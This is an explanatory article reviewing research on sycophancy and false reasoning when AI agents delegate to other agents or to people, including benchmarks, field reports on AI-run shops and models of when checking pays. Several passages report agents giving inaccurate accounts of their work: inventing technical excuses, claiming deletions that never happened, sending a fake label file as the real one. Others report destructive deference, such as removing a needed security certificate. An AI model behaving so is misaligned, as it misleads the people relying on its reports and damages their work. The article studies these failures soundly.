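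Without such an experiment, the overall risk is unknown, since it depends on how often each step goes wrong. If, for example, the assistant turned her mistaken view into a premise in 30% of cases, the subagent worked within that premise in 60% of those, and the assistant then dropped the subagent's caveat in 40% of those, about 7% of her mistakes would come back as unqualified confirmation. If the subagent always wrote down the caveat and the assistant always passed it on, that figure would fall to zero, even if the assistant's briefs were slanted.

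## What is known when an AI system gives work to a person?

No published experiment appears to have measured how often an AI system gives way to a person it has assigned work to, or how often it gives that person a false reason for the work. An assistant vetting a supplier, for example, may need the manager to log in to a records site, approve a payment or clarify what she wants. It may also hire someone she has never met to photograph the supplier's warehouse. Both people act on what the assistant tells them.

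Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence on AI agents through August 2026. They describe delegation from AI to people as mostly escalation, in which the agent asks for missing information, a decision or a physical action and keeps the rest of the job. They found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human workers across institutions, although parts of one exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to tools, supports requests for information that the user can accept, reject or cancel. Agent2Agent, a standard for passing tasks between agents, can pause a task until someone supplies input. These standards define how a request reaches a person, but they can't establish that the agent gave its real reason for asking.

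The table shows how sycophancy and unfaithfulness could appear in the supplier case. The examples are plausible mechanisms, not observed behaviour.

| What the assistant does | Possible sycophancy | Possible false reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hands a step back to the manager | Accepts her word that the records are clean, although the file she returns covers the wrong year | Says it can't open the records site, when it never tried |
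| Asks her to approve or clarify something | Doesn't ask which of two firms with the same name she means, because she dislikes questions | Says the supplier demands a deposit, when the assistant offered one to save time |
| Hires a photographer | Accepts a blurred picture because the photographer insists it is fine | Says the pictures are for an advertisement |

### Handing a step back

In one Reddit complaint that Mittal and colleagues collected, an agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it had a connector that let it use a Gmail account. They classed this as misstating the agent's tools, a category that made up 3.1% of the failures they counted.

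If the connector worked, the agent's statement was false but not necessarily unfaithful. The complaint doesn't show why the agent handed the email back. It may have overlooked the connector, in which case its mistaken belief was the real reason. Or it may have had another reason, such as caution about contacting strangers, and given inability as an excuse.

Pointing out the connector wouldn't show why the agent handed back the email either. An agent that had overlooked the connector would now send the email, but so might one that had a real reservation and dropped it as soon as the user objected. A better test would run the same task many times, with the connector more prominent in half of the runs. If the agent handed back the email far less often in those runs, it probably overlooked the connector in the others.

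The closest evidence of false reasons comes from simulated customer service. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes bank agents that invented technical obstacles when they couldn't complete a request. A mortgage agent told a customer that the "rate engine sync with the underwriting module is currently delayed", though its instructions said only that rate information was loading. Another agent, responding to a payroll query, blamed a backlog from end-of-month processing and promised to monitor the record and report back, though its instructions mentioned no such system.

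Such an excuse leaves the customer to wait or find another way to get an answer. If an assistant blamed a delayed court database, the manager might put off the contract for a week when she could have phoned the court. These examples show that agents can invent such excuses, but they all come from sessions with a persona that the paper calls a "commitment trap", so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary service.

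### Asking for approval or clarification

A sycophantic agent might avoid asking a question that its user would find annoying. Among the failures described on Reddit, acting without asking (4.2%) was more common than asking needlessly (1.2%), and one user complained that GitHub's Copilot didn't stop to ask when a human colleague would have. But an agent that had learned only to finish tasks quickly would skip the same questions, regardless of its user's preferences.

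A user's wishes should also affect how much an agent asks. If the manager says, "Don't bother me with details", an agent that chooses the file format itself is following instructions. But if it finds two firms with the supplier's name, one of them bankrupt, and picks the solvent one without asking, it has let her dislike of questions outweigh evidence that it needs an answer. An experiment would have to use tasks where the question is clearly necessary and vary only how the user feels about interruptions.

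Research on human approval mostly studies the person giving it. Zhu and Cai warn that agents may ask for approval too often, in overly technical terms, or after the important decision has been made. People may then approve out of habit, or accept a recommendation because the agent sounded confident. Their review discusses these risks but doesn't measure them. It cites Magentic-UI, a research prototype in which people plan work with agents and approve some of their actions. Its developers evaluated it with benchmarks, simulated users, qualitative studies and safety tests, but according to Zhu and Cai, the results don't show that frequent approvals remain effective over long periods or across many tasks.

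Other studies examine how people feel and behave when they hand over authority. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and others on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded its authority, even if they rated the result a success. In a report on research by the consultancy BCG, Fortune (2026) cites Kropp's view that employees were becoming lazier when they worked with AI tools presented as if they were human.

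None of this research measures whether the agent's request was honest. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals and gives a false but convincing reason in ten of them. A user who reads every word may approve all ten, and so may one who clicks without reading. A study of attention would distinguish these users but would not identify the false reasons. To identify them, researchers would need to know why the agent made each request, for example by introducing the cause themselves, as they do in hint tests.

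### Hiring a stranger

RentAHuman is an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Its listings have included taking photographs, attending meetings and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). Zhu and Cai, citing the site's documentation, write that an agent can search for workers, post a paid task, choose an applicant, inspect the evidence of the work and release the payment. The agent can therefore decide whether the work is good enough, and a worker's insistence could sway that decision.

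This arrangement also makes it unclear whom a sycophantic agent would try to please. If the photographer says that a blurred picture is the best anyone could take, an agent that accepts it pleases the photographer but fails the manager. An agent that rejects a good picture because the manager hoped to see a fuller warehouse pleases the manager but treats the photographer unfairly. Recording only how often agents accept work would not separate these two kinds of deference, because deferring to the worker raises the acceptance rate and deferring to the user can lower it.

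The worker may know very little about the purpose of the task. Krook quotes a listing in which an agent asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona. The instructions were clear but didn't explain why David needed a stranger to bring him a drink. Krook worries that someone could carry out part of a crime without knowing it, and that the law might then hold nobody responsible. Krook is making a legal argument about what could happen, and doesn't measure what agents tell the people they hire.

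Giving a false purpose for a task can harm the person who ordered the work as well as the person who does it. A photographer who believes the pictures are for an advertisement will probably choose the most flattering angles, which gives the manager misleading evidence about the warehouse. If the photographer had been told no purpose at all, they could have asked for one or photographed the whole building.

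Two studies have examined the marketplace's listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly active on 20 February 2026, when the platform advertised 539,000 registered workers. Zhu and Cai report that only 99 (32.7%) came through the channels meant for software. Most of the others presumably came through the website's interface for people, so much of this market may consist of people hiring people. The channel is an imperfect guide to who posted a listing, since an agent can use the website and a person can write a script that posts through the software channels.

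The researchers found listings that involved abuses such as credential fraud, impersonation and social media manipulation. Whoever posts such a task has a motive to disguise its purpose, because an honest explanation would deter many workers. But the researchers classified security risks and did not check whether the reasons in the listings were true.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) audited 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people independently recorded whether each listing asked for any of 11 kinds of evidence, repeated checks or action in the physical world, and a third settled their disagreements. The audit covers what requesters demand in advance, not what workers submit. An agent could demand strict proof in its listing and still back down when a worker objected, so measuring deference would require the submissions,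 the messages that followed and the payment decisions. The platform may hold such records, but neither study used them.

### Software that already manages people

For years, software has assigned tasks to many workers in ride-hailing and logistics, set their performance targets and enforced rules of behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research that links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. They conclude that current delegation from AI to people does not account for workers' welfare or longer-term effects on society.

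These outcomes provide little evidence about sycophancy or faithfulness. A driver could suffer the same stress whether the software gave the true reason for a low rating or a false one. Workers also have little opportunity to persuade a system that assigns work by a fixed formula. They can persuade a language model that discusses the rota with them, so findings about older systems may not apply to it.

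Surveys of managers are slightly more relevant. The software vendor Kashi quotes a 2025 OECD brief on managers' worries about these systems. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), being unable to follow the system's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). The second worry is about missing explanations, so an unfaithful system could remove it by giving a clear but false one.

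### Shops and cafés run by AI agents

Andon Labs, an AI research company, has put AI agents in charge of real businesses. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna hired the shop's staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent for the company's café advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

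Luna seems to have been a lenient manager. According to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, it answered "no worries" when employees were late and gave them days off even when this forced the shop to close. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his supervisor as close to a "non-entity".

In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and had received a formal warning, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Andon Labs said a human manager would probably have made the same decision sooner.

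*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. Forgetting is a simpler explanation for the delay than deference to the worker, since a manager that has lost track of a rule will tolerate lateness even if it has no wish to please. The reminder also makes the dismissal harder to interpret. If the reminder came from Andon Labs, Luna could have read it as a hint about what its operators wanted.

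The days off are more plausible examples of sycophancy, because closing the shop has an obvious cost. But it isn't clear from the published accounts how many requests Luna refused, or whether it would have kept the shop open if nobody had asked. Researchers could test the effect of an employee's request by giving Luna the same rota with and without one, and asking each time whether the shop should open.

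Luna also gave a false reason in a phone interview with NBC, when it explained why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, which doesn't sell tea. Moneywise reports that Luna emailed minutes later to correct the mistake, writing "I struggle with fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". The explanation of the tea can't have been faithful, since there was no decision to explain. The email's account of the error may also be unfaithful, because models often give plausible but wrong reasons when asked about their own behaviour. Nobody has published a count of how often Luna told its employees something false.

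Staff at the Stockholm café objected when the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as Willison (2026) recounts from Andon Labs' own description. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The employees were right and had a good reason, so changing course was the correct response. To detect sycophancy, a researcher would need employees to object when they were wrong, such as by insisting that a late delivery had arrived on time.

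## How can a delegator check what it is told?

A manager who reads a single report can't compare it with the one she would have received if she hadn't stated her opinion. She must either spot deference to that opinion in the text or set up a check.

### Do people notice without help?

Some users notice sycophancy, and a few have invented tests for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users pointed to effusive praise for ordinary questions. Others tested ChatGPT deliberately. One, who relied on it for a start-up, proposed weak business ideas to see whether it would object, and it endorsed them all. Users also repeated a question with a different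 slant, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and compared the replies.

The study can't show what share of users notice, because people who never noticed had little reason to post about it. A small experiment suggests that most beginners don't notice. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on the student's misconceptions, but one also had instructions to be sycophantic. On average, students achieved about 5% of the possible improvement with the sycophantic chatbot and 49% with the other.

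The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked what differed between them, 12 students had noticed nothing, five mentioned things such as formatting or tone, and only seven described anything like excessive agreement. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open questions. The students did say that the sycophantic chatbot gave them fewer alternative ideas and that their programs had improved less, but most didn't identify the cause. Nobody had warned them about sycophancy, so users who are warned might do better.

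User satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the unmodified model (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful.

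The policy questions had no right answers, so this result doesn't show that people prefer errors. They may also have disliked the accurate version's tone. But a company that chose its assistant by user ratings would have picked the one that gave in to users more often.

### How a checking habit can reward agreement

People who do check tend to look harder at answers that surprise them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, argue that this habit could itself make sycophancy pay. Their model is mathematical and works as follows:

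1. A user has an initial estimate of some quantity. The AI model sees noisy evidence and moves from her estimate towards that evidence by a fraction β, which is larger when the evidence is more reliable.
2. The company advertises a high reliability, β_H. On the user's topic the true figure may be lower, β_L, and she doesn't know which applies.
3. The company decides in advance how its less reliable model will turn an honest estimate into an answer. It wants the user to believe that the model is as good as advertised, and gains nothing from agreement as such.
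4. The user sees the answer and sometimes checks it, which reveals the truth. She then judges how likely it is that a model of the advertised quality gave that answer.

Suppose a manager expects a supplier to make 50 late deliveries next year, and the assistant's honest estimate is 60. A reliable model puts more weight on its evidence, so its answers tend to lie further from what the user expected. Bold answers therefore look reliable. If she checks every answer with the same probability a, the company does best by multiplying the distance from her expectation by a factor k, which solves:

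1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = aβ_L(k − 1)/(1 − β_H)

The left side is the benefit of stretching the answers slightly further, which makes them look more like a reliable model's. The right side is the drawback, because a check shows that a stretched answer is further from the truth. The table uses the values from Cheng and Reshidi's example, β_H = 0.97 and β_L = 0.3.

| Share of answers checked | Factor k | An honest estimate of 60 becomes |
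|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 68 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 62 |
| All | 1.06 | 61 |

Checking at a constant rate reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The exaggeration left in the last row is small because the company advertises near-perfect reliability. With β_H = 0.8, the factor would be 1.23 even if the manager checked everything.

Now suppose she checks surprising answers more often. A check tends to hurt the less reliable model, because even its honest estimates miss by more than the advertised model's would. The company therefore gains by keeping answers close to her expectation, where she rarely looks. When the advertised reliability is nearly perfect, the company simply tries to minimise:

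chance of a check × (average squared error of an honest estimate + squared distortion)

Suppose the average squared error is 100, a typical miss of about 10 deliveries. The manager checks 20% of answers that match her expectation of 50, and one percentage point more for each delivery by which an answer differs from it. If the company reports its honest estimate of 60, its expected penalty is 30% × 100 = 30. If it reports 58, the expected penalty is 28% × (100 + 4) = 29.1, so the company prefers to shade its answer towards her expectation. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, where the checking rate rises steeply from zero to a quarter, the best policy shades about 85% of estimates towards the user's belief and exaggerates the rest. If the rate rises too gently, the best policy can be to exaggerate every estimate.

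The weakest assumption is that companies choose how their models report to protect a reputation, and that users know the policy. Cheng and Reshidi point out that a company can't weigh each query but can set the general pattern during training. They offer no evidence that any company does so. Training could produce a similar pattern by accident if users penalise the errors they find but seldom look for errors in welcome answers. But base models already lean towards a stated opinion before developers train them on human feedback, so this could be only one of several causes.

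It is also unclear whether a rational user would check surprising answers more. Within the model, a surprising answer is more likely to come from the reliable version, which is a reason to check it less. Checking it more makes sense only if more is at stake when the answer is surprising, for instance because the manager's employer blames her only when she chooses someone other than the usual supplier.

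Researchers could test the theory's prediction that sycophancy fades both on topics where a model is nearly as good as advertised and on topics where it is very poor. Even if no company behaves strategically, the manager has a reason to check more than just the surprising answers, since otherwise she will never find errors that match her expectations.

### When is checking worth its cost?

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Checking pays when this amount is positive:

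(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that the check finds the error) × (value of redoing the task) − (cost of the check)

Suppose an AI vets suppliers correctly 90% of the time, and a correct verdict is worth £10,000 more to the manager than a wrong one. If she finds an error, she can vet the supplier by hand, which takes £1,000 of working time and gives the right verdict 95% of the time. Each error she finds is therefore worth £8,500 to her (95% of £10,000, minus £1,000). Since the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check that finds 80% of errors is worth £680, and she should use it if it costs £300. At that price, she should skip a check that finds only 20% of errors, because it is worth £170.

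The manager with weak checks will still delegate, because unchecked delegation is worth £9,000 to her and working by hand is worth £8,500, even though the accuracy of her verdicts falls from 95% to 90%. Her employer may have far more at stake. If a correct verdict is worth £50,000 to the company, even her weak check is worth £930, and the company would gain more still if she did the vetting herself. The people who check too little are therefore those whose checks find few errors and who bear little of the cost of a mistake, and they needn't be lazy or overconfident.

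A better AI system can make this worse. If its accuracy rises to 97%, the skilled checker's £680 falls to £204, and she stops checking too. The accuracy of her verdicts then falls from 97.6% with the weaker system to 97%. Huang and colleagues describe a related effect, in which people with weak checks are tempted to stop working by hand when the system is more capable. A slight difference in skill can also move someone abruptly from doing all the work to delegating all of it.

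Employers could reward checking that they can observe, and in the model this leads more people to check. In practice, people may respond by only appearing to check, for example by opening files without reading them.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on radiologists reading chest X-rays. One clinician working alone got 44.7% of 38 cases entirely right, compared with 39.5% with AI help and 36.8% for the AI alone. They infer that the clinician's checks found about 9% of the AI's errors. The difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is only one case, so the estimate shows how to apply the model but does not test it.

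In the model, the manager's chance of finding an error depends only on a fixed level of skill. This is doubtful for sycophancy, because she is probably least likely to find an error that matches what she already believes. Her checks could then be less useful than she thinks, even if she is good at finding ordinary mistakes.

### Splitting a task until someone can check each part

A delegator can also make checking easier by changing the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part suits an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof. The table applies the rule to vetting a supplier.

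| Part of the task | How the manager could check it |
|---|---|
| State the firm's debts | Compare the figure with the filed accounts |
| Calculate the share of late deliveries | Recount from the delivery records |
| List lawsuits against the firm | Look up each case; only a new search would reveal a missing one |
| Decide whether the firm is sound enough | No test settles this |

The first two parts leave little room for deference, because a flattering figure would fail the check. The delegator can confirm the lawsuits on the list, but that won't show whether the agent left any out. The final decision requires weighing late deliveries against low debts. Splitting it into smaller judgements wouldn't help, because someone would still have to combine them. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what they value and give repeated feedback.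 A sycophantic agent can learn from that feedback what the person wants to hear.

An assistant can also slant the choice of parts. If it knows the manager likes the firm and leaves lawsuits off the list, every remaining part can pass its check while the verdict is wrong. The manager could reduce this risk by settling the list before anyone looks at a particular supplier.

Verification takes resources, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping the procedure for short, low-stakes tasks. They propose the procedure but report no experiment on whether it works.

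### Comparing four practical checks

A delegator who can't verify everything still has several partial checks, which catch different problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the user's opinion | Deference to that opinion | Preferences that the agent finds or infers elsewhere | Experiments with and without a stated opinion |
| Reading logs instead of reports | False claims about what the agent did | Weak effort and the real reasons for a verdict | Experiments and company monitoring |
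| Random audits | Any error that redoing the work would reveal, including welcome ones | Errors in the work that nobody audits | Theory, from Cheng and Reshidi |
| A second system with no stake in agreement | Errors that the two systems don't share | Errors that they do share | Partial, from tests of automated detectors |

**Withholding the opinion** has the most direct support, from the hint tests. Telling a model to disregard the opinion is much less dependable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested disputes in which one party was the user. Telling the models to ignore which party was the user had little effect on a small Qwen model and only slightly reduced the bias in GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that a similar instruction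 made a Llama model agree more, while two Claude models overcorrected and disagreed with users more than they did without it. Mehta found that requiring a model to list its influences can also lower its accuracy.

The manager can withhold her opinion by asking "What are the strengths and weaknesses of this firm?" instead of "This firm seems sound, doesn't it?" A Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study recommended the same tactic. Neutral wording won't be enough if the agent can read the emails in which she praises the supplier, so a reviewer should receive only the files it needs. If her opinion rests on facts that the files don't contain, the reviewer will lack those facts too. She can supply them without her conclusion.

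Logs have exposed agents that promised one method and used another, but logs can be long and may contain private data. Tomašev and colleagues note that the effort of reading long records makes errors harder to spot. For sensitive work, they suggest that a trusted service could confirm the agent's progress without releasing the raw log.

**Random audits** correct for the habit of checking only surprises. In the earlier example, 80 of the sycophantic assistant's 175 approvals were bad, compared with 20 of the sound assistant's 110. If the manager redid 20 randomly chosen approvals from each, she could expect about nine bad ones from the sycophantic assistant and about four from the sound one. She would then know which assistant to trust, though most of the bad approvals would still go through. She would also have to judge the audited cases without seeing the assistant's verdict, or she might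 just confirm it.

**A second system** has no incentive to agree if it receives neither the manager's opinion nor the first system's verdict, and if its developer didn't train it to please either of them. The last condition is hard to meet with a commercial assistant. Using a model from a different company helps because similar systems tend to fail together, a risk Tomašev and colleagues also raise. In one experiment, showing models how sycophantic their peers had been improved group votes, but the user was always wrong.

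The second system could instead look for sycophancy in the first one's replies. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) trained detectors to warn users about sycophantic replies. The detectors performed much worse on replies from models that were not in the training data, because sycophancy takes a somewhat different form in each model. Companies that relied on such a detector would have to retest it whenever they changed their assistant.

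## Which studies exist, and which are missing?

Most research on sycophancy and faithfulness tests models that answer questions, and far less tests agents that do work for someone. Mittal and colleagues measured this imbalance in their study of Reddit complaints and experienced users. For each of their 23 types of failure, they assessed how mature the research was and whether it covered agents acting for a user.

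### Research attention and users' experience

The team first tried counting papers and processed more than 4,000 of them. A count couldn't distinguish scattered work from a field with shared terms and tests, so they looked instead for seven signs of a mature research community:

- a seminal paper
- a survey of the field
- a benchmark that other researchers have reused
- methods of detection or prevention from at least two independent groups
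- a workshop
- a tutorial
- a dedicated conference track or special issue

Claude Opus 5 ran the search. It first identified the terms researchers use for each failure, then used those terms to search for the seven signs. It ran 1,205 web searches and found 214 items, which covered three settings.

| Setting | Items |
|---|---|
| Work that doesn't involve language models, such as research on pilots who stick to an outdated plan | 48 |
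| Language models or agents, with no user's expectations at stake | 146 |
| Agents acting for a user, judged against what that user expected | 20 |

Almost every type of misrepresentation, including false reports of work, has a seminal paper, a benchmark and a line of methods to counter it. But none of this research tested models in settings where a user had expectations about the result.

Even that may overstate the amount of research on work reports. For an agent misreporting its actions, the appendix lists the search term "CoT unfaithfulness" first, followed by others such as "LLM deception" and "false success". A hint test can show that a reasoning trace left out the user's opinion, but not whether an agent opened the 50 contracts it says it read. The only term for agreement bias is "sycophancy", which is also the first term for over-positivity, so the two categories draw on much the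 same literature.

Mittal and colleagues then gave each failure a maturity score from 0 to 3. A failure scored 0 if nobody had studied it in language models, 1 if it had been studied in language models but not in agents acting for a user, and 2 or 3 if it had been studied in such agents, depending on how many workshops, tutorials and tracks existed. Eleven of the 23 failures scored 1 and only three scored 3. Failures that a larger share of survey participants had experienced tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46). For example, most participants asked about it had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but the search found only three papers proposing remedies, none of them about agents acting for a user. Only one participant had seen an agent expose private information, a failure that scored 3.

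With 23 categories, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.73 to −0.06, and only 14 to 17 people rated each failure. A low score also doesn't mean researchers have ignored a problem. Overconfidence had 23 items, more than any other failure, along with its own workshop, tutorial and track, but none of the items concerned agents acting for a user. Mittal and colleagues also point out that attention shouldn't simply follow frequency, because a rare leak of private information can do great harm.

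The review warns that a blank in its results shows only that the search found nothing, not that no work exists. One author checked 98 of the items. All were real, although 11 fitted their category only partly and four didn't fit it at all. This check can't reveal studies the search missed. The review describes the field as of September 2026 and is already slightly out of date.

### Two newer tests of agents at work

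*You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, also from September, tests whether agents leave correct work unchanged when it is falsely blamed for a problem. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent either inherits correct work or first completes and checks the work itself. A later message or file contains a false claim that this work caused a problem. The agent can find evidence that supports the work, but it can't access the facts that would settle the matter. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

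Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the certificate and that no replacement existed, but removed the certificate anyway, cutting off secure access. Weaker models mostly accepted the manager's explanation and acted on it. In 59% of the runs where Opus 5 did damage, it had already found and used the evidence supporting the work.

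The accusation was false in every task, so an agent that refused all corrections would have done no damage, even if it had ignored the evidence. The remedies were also tested only against false accusations. A rule requiring agents to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% in two models, but the experiment doesn't show how often the rule would block a needed correction.

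In October, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report their work truthfully to a user. Nine models did everyday tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. The researchers added one of six kinds of pressure to each task, including a user's mistaken premise, an order from an authority and a tool that returned corrupted data. Each of the 477 pressured versions had a counterpart without the pressure. An AI auditor compared the agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and looked for false claims, omissions and evasive wording. An agent did not count as deceptive if it admitted that it had failed.

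Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of misleading reports. In one task it used up its quota of email queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. In the runs where the auditor reached a verdict, it found no misleading reports from Claude Opus 5. The auditor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was one of the nine models tested, so it may have judged some models' wording more leniently than others'.

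### Coverage by direction of delegation

The table lists the strongest known study for each combination of direction and problem, first in the laboratory and then in products that people use.

| Direction | Sycophancy | Faithful reasoning | Truthful reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to AI | Laboratory: *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In use: Anthropic's count of guidance conversations | Laboratory: Gema and colleagues, on preferences in messages and tool output. In use: none known | Laboratory: *AgentDecept*, by Zhang and colleagues. In use: Mittal and colleagues, from users' accounts |
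| AI to AI | Laboratory: Xie and colleagues, on agents that follow subordinates' reviews. In use: none known | Laboratory: none known. In use: none known | Laboratory: Stojanovska and colleagues, on obstacles that subagents left out. In use: none known |
| AI to person | Laboratory: none known. In use: none known | Laboratory: none known. In use: none known |

Laboratory studies cover five of the nine combinations, and product studies cover two. Both product studies concern people who give work to AI, but neither measures how often delegated tasks go wrong. Anthropic counted requests for personal advice, and Mittal and colleagues counted complaints and recollections.

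"None known" is a weaker claim than "none exists", for the reason Mittal and colleagues give. The blanks in the bottom row are the least certain, because relevant work could appear in labour research, law or human-computer interaction under terms that AI researchers don't use.

Some research comes close to filling the bottom row. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* found invented excuses in simulated customer service, and journalists have described an AI shop manager who gave staff days off too easily, but neither source measures how often this happens. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines several agents that share one person's attention and must each decide whether to ask a question, search the records or get on with other work. It addresses timing, but an agent could ask at the right moment and still give a false reason for asking. Zhu and Cai list further issues that arise when agents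 hire people through a marketplace, including consent, pay, screening for prohibited tasks and dispute resolution, but they don't list whether the agent gives the worker its real reason for the task.

### Different names and missing users

Researchers who study the same failure often don't find one another's work because they use different names for the failure. For the 23 failures, Mittal and colleagues kept 74 terms that independent groups use and discarded 233 others. Unrelated papers use the terms "infinite agentic loop", "semantic livelock" and "agent loops" for agents that keep running without making progress. Research on false work reports likewise appears under several names, including deception, dishonesty, false success and unfaithful reasoning.

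A search for sycophancy will also turn up work on a different problem. Shin uses "False Compliance Sycophancy" for agents that agree to a procedure and then take a shortcut, which they can do without moving towards anything the user believes. Combining the findings from such a search into one rate would average measurements of different behaviours.

Most tests of agents also have no user. Researchers can score a finished task automatically, but to test for deference they need someone with an opinion the agent could defer to. The roughly 75 benchmarks that Shin surveyed all score the outcome, which can reward a misleading agent. In one *AgentDecept* task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a text file with the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable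 label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for delegated tasks published in November, includes a simulated user whom the agent has to consult for missing information. It scores finishing the task and following instructions about how to work separately. A simulated user like this could help measure sycophancy, but researchers would have to give it a mistaken opinion in some runs and none in others. They would also need to check that it objects and insists as real people do.

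### What developers disclose

Companies hold the records needed to fill the "in use" gaps, so outside researchers have to rely on what users post or remember. Even Anthropic, which has such records, could not tell what people did with Claude's advice, and it suggests follow-up interviews. Mittal and colleagues propose that companies share privacy-protecting "delegation traces", which would pair what a user expected with what the agent did.

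Reasoning is even harder to study in products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten show users detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. Another six show a summary of the reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Outside researchers can run hint tests on all 16, but when one of those six doesn't admit to using a hint, the summary may have omitted the admission. Researchers who want complete traces mostly use open models, which is why much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from models that few people delegate work to.

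The index also shows how little developers publish about safety.

| What the developer discloses | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from its own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just the underlying model | 4 |
| Nothing about whether the agent identifies itself as AI by default | 21 |

Testing the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's tools, memory and instructions also shape what it does. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* reports that Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs with one company's agent software and in 43.1% with another's. Leon Staufer, the index's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

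The lack of information about whether an agent identifies itself as AI matters most when the agent gives work to people. A photographer who doesn't know that the client is an AI system can't report being misled by one, so such cases may never reach researchers.

Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents for the AI Agent Index, and a developer may have run safety tests without publishing them. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 23% of the companies responded when asked to correct their entries, and only four gave substantive comments. The findings are almost a year old. They describe safety disclosure in general, so a developer could do well on every measure and still publish nothing about sycophancy.

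### A missing experiment: the user's belief in the brief

Nobody appears to have measured whether a subagent adopts a user's false belief when the orchestrator passes it on. This is an important gap, and outside researchers could fill it without a company's help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* provides the nearest evidence. In tasks where an accusation reached work that the agent was handing to subagents, an average of 36% of later checks failed, compared with 12% in tasks where one agent continued a long job. But the two groups contained different tasks, and the benchmark scores each run as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the orchestrator or the subagent yielded to the accusation.

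A direct test could use the supplier example:

1. Researchers write files on 690 invented suppliers. Each file contains evidence that the firm is unsound, such as an unpaid loan in a note to the accounts, which a careful reader would find.
2. They write two briefs for each file, in place of the orchestrator. Both ask the subagent to find out whether the firm is financially sound. One adds, "The manager believes that it is." The other adds a sentence of similar length that should make no difference, such as the name of the manager's office. It shouldn't mention a deadline, because deadlines changed how agents behaved in Shin's experiment.
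3. A fresh copy of the same subagent works from each brief with the same tools. The software logs every file it opens.
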